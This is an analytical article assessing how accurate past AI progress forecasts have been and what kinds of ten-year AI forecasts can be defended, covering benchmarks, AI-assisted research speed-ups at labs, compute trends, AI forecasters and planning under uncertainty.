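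Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so developments took roughly one and a half times as long as in the scenario. By July 2026, with more data, the figure was about 75%. These percentages depend on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged them within categories first, which they thought was fairer, but counting each prediction separately gives a 2025 mean of 75% and median of 84%.

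The scenario overestimated progress most on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The prediction for time horizons is harder to judge because the original graph contained an error. AI progressed at 66% of the pace shown on that graph and 104% of the pace on a corrected version. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

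Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and Lifland had an interest in the result when they graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction with its verdict and chose an average that made them look worse. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It also shows how much a forecast date can change with recent news. In February 2026 Kokotajlo gave 2029 as his median for the full automation of coding. By November he was writing that AI's rapid self-improvement would happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

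The main new evidence was a report by METR, which concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is. The 2016 survey had already asked about the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half of the researchers asked thought the argument was unlikely to be right, and 29% thought it likely. A doubling of speed is much less than an explosion, but the argument does require AI to speed up AI research in this way.

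Company leaders have also been too optimistic. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes a January 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In late 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk's claim is too vague to score properly, but in April 2026 the best measured model could still reliably complete only software tasks of about an hour and a half. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expect within six months takes six to 18 months. That error is modest for a six-month forecast, but with the same proportional error over ten years, something forecast for 2036 might not happen until the 2050s.

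### Near hits in 2025

Forecasts for a single year have been much better. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest project ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the results with the AI Digest. In the table, the scores in brackets are those after results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, were released. Some participants had seen the o3 results before they answered.

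| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
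| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The participants did better than a "no change" forecast on all five tests. The advantage was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was seven points too high and a forecast of no progress beyond o3 would have been nine points too low. On FrontierMath and RE-Bench, the median forecast was almost exactly right.

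This was an unusual group, drawn mostly from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years earlier than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed at about the same time. Within the group, Epoch AI found no evidence that expecting fast progress made people better forecasters. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

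Cotra came third in the survey, five years after publishing a model that now looks 20 years too slow. She may have learned from the earlier errors. The one-year questions were also much easier, because she had the current scores and only had to predict how they would change over the next year.

The participants were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI suggests these forecasts were worse partly because participants had less good data to extrapolate from.

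### Revenue and the wider economy

AI revenue has grown fast, but the economy has not yet changed much as a result. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no big effect on GDP or employment by now. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

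The averages may hide effects on particular groups. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a Stanford study of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does some of the work, such as programming. By June 2026 their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. Research in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours. The American and Danish results could differ because of what was measured or the labour market as much as because of AI.

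Correctly predicting a small effect is also easier than it sounds, because assuming no change gives the same answer. The executives' next forecast is harder to get right. They expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the following three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

### Do benchmarks overstate what AI can do?

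The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI looks so far ahead of many forecasts because people measure it on the wrong tasks. Benchmarks need problems that a computer can mark, so they favour tidy tasks with clear answers. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared benchmarks with data on how AI performs in everyday work inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and unclear or impossible requests.

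Estimates based on benchmarks gave time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100. Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* had expected a gap, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the software can be up to ten times faster. But the gap was much bigger than tenfold, and Naam found that it had been growing, because the horizon for real work at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

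One reply is that AI companies now rely on AI for a large part of their research, which they would be unlikely to do if it were useful only on tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's software, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

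This reply shows that AI is useful, but it does not refute Naam's figures. People can divide a long project into short tasks and check each result, so AI could write nearly all the code while rarely working alone for more than 15 minutes. Even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people solve in hours or days. The 26% is harder to reconcile with very short tasks, but it comes from the company's own assessment and measures how much work AI did, not how long each task was.

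Naam's objection also does little to defend the experts who expected slow progress on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, because they were forecasting scores on those tests, and the scores rose much faster than they expected. The objection matters more for anyone who uses the scores to predict when AI will do a researcher's whole job.

For that purpose, whether the gap keeps growing matters more than its size. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so if time horizons double every four months, AI would reach any given task length in real work about 20 months after reaching it on benchmarks. If real work is improving more slowly than benchmarks, the delay gets longer every year, and dates based on benchmark trends could be wrong by a decade. The comparison at OpenAI covers only a few months, too short a period to tell a lasting difference in growth from a temporary one.

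## What kind of ten-year AI forecast can be defended?

In 2026, a forecaster can defend a range of dates for a clearly defined threshold, or a wide range for a quantity such as the price of computing. A single date for human-level AI or a narrow estimate of AI's effects on society in 2036 is much harder to defend. The main difficulty is that AI may be changing the speed of AI research.

### Computing power and its price

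Forecasts of the price of computing have the best support, because that price has fallen steadily for decades. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula gave a typical ten-year error of a factor of 2.4. On that basis, a 95% range would run from about a fifth to almost six times the central forecast.

The amount of computing that developers use to train a model is harder to forecast. It has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would be 370,000 times larger in 2036. If a training run costs $1 billion today and computing becomes ten times cheaper, the 2036 run would still cost $37 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year, so growth has to slow before then. If growth slows to 40% a year in 2030, the total increase by 2036 is about 1,300-fold. If it slows in 2033, the increase is about 22,000-fold. A defensible range for the increase is therefore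 hundreds of times to tens of thousands of times.

Chip supplies have already slowed this growth once. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that one training run of 10²⁷ calculations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's processors for three months in 2025. GPT-5, released that year, used less computing for its initial training than the model before it, but AI kept improving. A good forecast of computing power is therefore not enough to forecast what AI will be able to do.

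### Scores on defined tasks

Scores on leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years of the benchmarks' release, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A forecast that AI will have solved today's benchmarks by 2036 is therefore safe, but it gives planners very little information.

Time horizons have no maximum, but a small difference in their assumed growth rate makes a huge difference to a ten-year forecast. In May 2026, the longest measured horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours. If horizons double every year, they will reach about a year and a half of full-time work by May 2036. If they double every four months, they will reach more than a million years, which is meaningless.

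A forecast of when AI will reach a fixed threshold has a much narrower range. With the same two growth rates, AI would complete month-long tasks on these tests between spring 2028 and early 2032. The starting point is lower for everyday work, where Naam put the horizon inside OpenAI at only 16 minutes. From there, the same growth rates give a date between late 2029 and early 2036, or later if AI keeps improving more slowly at everyday work than on benchmarks. A forecaster could reasonably be about 90% sure that AI will do month-long, well-defined programming tasks by 2036, but should be less sure about ordinary projects.

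### The arrival of a new method

A forecaster can give a probability that another important method will arrive without knowing what it will be. Reasoning models are the latest such method. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability sped up at about the time these models appeared. Developers changed several things in the same few months, including how much computing power models used to answer a question, so the speed-up can't be credited to one invention.

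AI has had three major new methods in 15 years, or one every five years: the image-recognition network of 2012, the transformer of 2017 and the reasoning models of 2024. If such methods arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within ten years is 1 − *e*⁻², or 86%. If they arrive only once a decade, it is 63%. Three events are a small sample, and another forecaster might choose different ones, so anything from 60% to 95% seems reasonable.

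A new method would not necessarily speed up AI progress. Exame's *Por que a AGI pode não chegar como ‘momento ChatGPT’* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind paper that gives no dates for human-level AI and allows for the possibility that current methods will reach their limits before 2030. If they do, a new method might be needed just to continue the existing trend.

### Effects on work and society

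Forecasts of social effects need the widest ranges, because those effects depend on what AI can do, how quickly people adopt it, and how laws and prices respond. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, AI researchers' date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap was still 56 years in the December 2024 survey, which suggests that the steps beyond HLMI are very uncertain.

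AI's small effect on employment so far supports a narrow forecast for next year, but not for 2036. US output per hour of work has usually grown by 1–3% a year, or 10–34% over a decade. A forecast of 10–34% growth by 2036 would fit that history, but it would rule out a larger effect from AI than from earlier technologies.

Two conditional forecasts of output would be more useful, one assuming AI can do most office work cheaply by 2030 and one assuming it can't. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for another reason, which is that officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether anything they do would change it.

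### When progress changes its own speed

Trend models assume that progress will continue at about its past rate, apart from random shocks. But if AI does more of the research that improves AI, each advance could speed up the next. The table uses an invented example to show what happens if a measure of AI ability first doubles in one year and later doublings are slower or faster.

| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | Growth over ten years |
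|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 40 months | 150-fold |
| The same time | 36 months | 1,000-fold |
| 5% less than the last | 34 months | 12,000-fold |
| 10% less than the last | 33 months | No limit |

The last row has no upper limit because its doubling times add up to only ten years, however many doublings there are. In reality, some resource would run out first. After about three years, the four cases differ by only seven months, which noisy measurements could easily hide. A forecaster can therefore fit the past well and still have almost no idea where the trend will be in 2036.

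### What three companies have measured

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) contains the most striking sign of a change in speed. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

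Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, and colleagues report that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). OpenAI expects important new abilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. From 0.76, the loss would reach that range in about half a year at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

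The new rate can't last until 2036. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and it can't reach zero because no model can predict every word of an unfamiliar text. OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss can go.

OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automation, although AI helped design its latest models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions a concern that the sudden change is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. He also points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older and far less capable. The loss doesn't measure improvements from later training, so progress in ability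 may not have sped up by the same amount.

METR estimates that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, based on an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up surprised some well-informed people, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

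Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by contrast, describes "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, Google DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data fit both no change and a moderate speed-up. The article also reports that AI had written more than 75% of the lab's working code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human editing.

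Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said development was faster because AI was helping to build its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He may have been describing newer models, but he gave no measurements to replace those in the report.

These results may not contradict each other, since the companies have different models and used different measures. Together, they make a constant rate of progress a poor assumption, but they don't show how the rate will change over ten years.

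### What could slow it down

Progress depends on more than how fast researchers work. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet progress had only about doubled. They may have overestimated their productivity, but a bottleneck could also explain the gap. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets only 1.85 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would get only twice as fast until AI also sped up the other half.

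Some of that work is difficult for current AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They did well at monitoring training runs (79%) but badly at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another test, in which six AI models tried to speed up an already highly optimised training program. With up to $10,000 each, the best two made it only 1% and 1.5% faster. The models were publicly available, so newer ones may do better.

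Progress also depends on chips, electricity and buildings, and testing a new idea may require a large experiment. Governments could require safety tests or waiting periods. Such limits make endless acceleration implausible, but they don't rule out several years of very fast progress before 2036. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further gains at Anthropic, though Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report.

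Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research vary widely. A simple model listed in METR's *Notes* predicts 99% automation around 2032, whereas staff at three leading AI companies told the consultancy Gladstone AI that they expected self-improvement to begin in earnest within 3–12 months. A forecaster should give some probability to both timelines, and to a date after 2036.

### Can AI systems make better forecasts?

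AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, including those on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, according to a 2026 Astral Codex Ten article. The strongest AI forecasters are specialised systems, but general models are only about six months behind. People kept a narrow lead in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest.

This makes good short-range forecasts much cheaper. A planner who once had to hire a team for weeks can now ask hundreds of questions and repeat them whenever there is news. AI systems could also forecast the effects of many different policies, although in a test about a year earlier they did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

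The best human and AI forecasters have not solved the problem of forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Both tend to start from how often similar things happened before, which works badly when a field speeds up. Telling an AI model to assume fast progress doesn't easily correct this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the model just raises all its AI estimates, without working out what would follow.

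Nobody knows how accurate AI forecasters are over ten years, because none has existed long enough. Testing them on old questions doesn't solve this, because the answers are in their training data. Suppose a researcher asks a current model to forecast, as if it were January 2016, whether the UK will vote that year to leave the European Union. If the model gives a 90% chance, it may be drawing on the referendum result. Blocking its access to recent websites wouldn't prevent this.

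Testing a model like Talkie, but trained only on text from before 2016, would be fairer. Its developers would have to exclude old web pages that someone later updated. The model would also have less training text than today's systems, so its score might not apply to them, and the wording of the questions could still reveal what happened after 2016. Researchers can at least save forecasts for 2036 now, along with the exact model and instructions, but those models will be long out of date by the time anyone can check the forecasts.

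### Deciding without a trusted date

Many decisions don't require predicting exactly when a change will happen. Suppose a city could spend $10 million on retraining that would save $100 million if AI removes many clerical jobs by 2036. On average, the spending pays off if the chance of those job losses is above 10%, so it is justified whether experts put the chance at 20% or 70%.

Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AI forecasts as scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for an attack without agreeing on how likely it is. Officials can then look for measures that help in several scenarios. But scenarios include only what their writers can imagine, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. A government that can prepare for only two of five scenarios also needs at least rough probabilities to choose between them.

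Planners can also agree in advance which signs would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Writing these signs down early makes them harder to explain away later. But the measurements may be too poor when planners need them most. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon at a 50% success rate was estimated at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

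A stronger approach ties a commitment to a measurement. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not pass it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. His main example, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, is that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on an index of ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Developers might also learn to manipulate any single measure, so Kaplan prefers a combination that includes ability tests and outside auditors working inside the companies.

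The more basic objection is that a developer may be the judge of its own commitment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Pauses can be equally hard to check. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the training begin.

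Forecasters can also revise their estimates often. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explain why the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, needed an update within the year. By the time of the update, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. But frequent revisions can make people overreact to the latest result, and a power company can't redesign a half-built plant every month. A company planning a plant to supply data centres can decide in stages, for example by securing the site and permits now and ordering the turbines only if later forecasts still support the plant.
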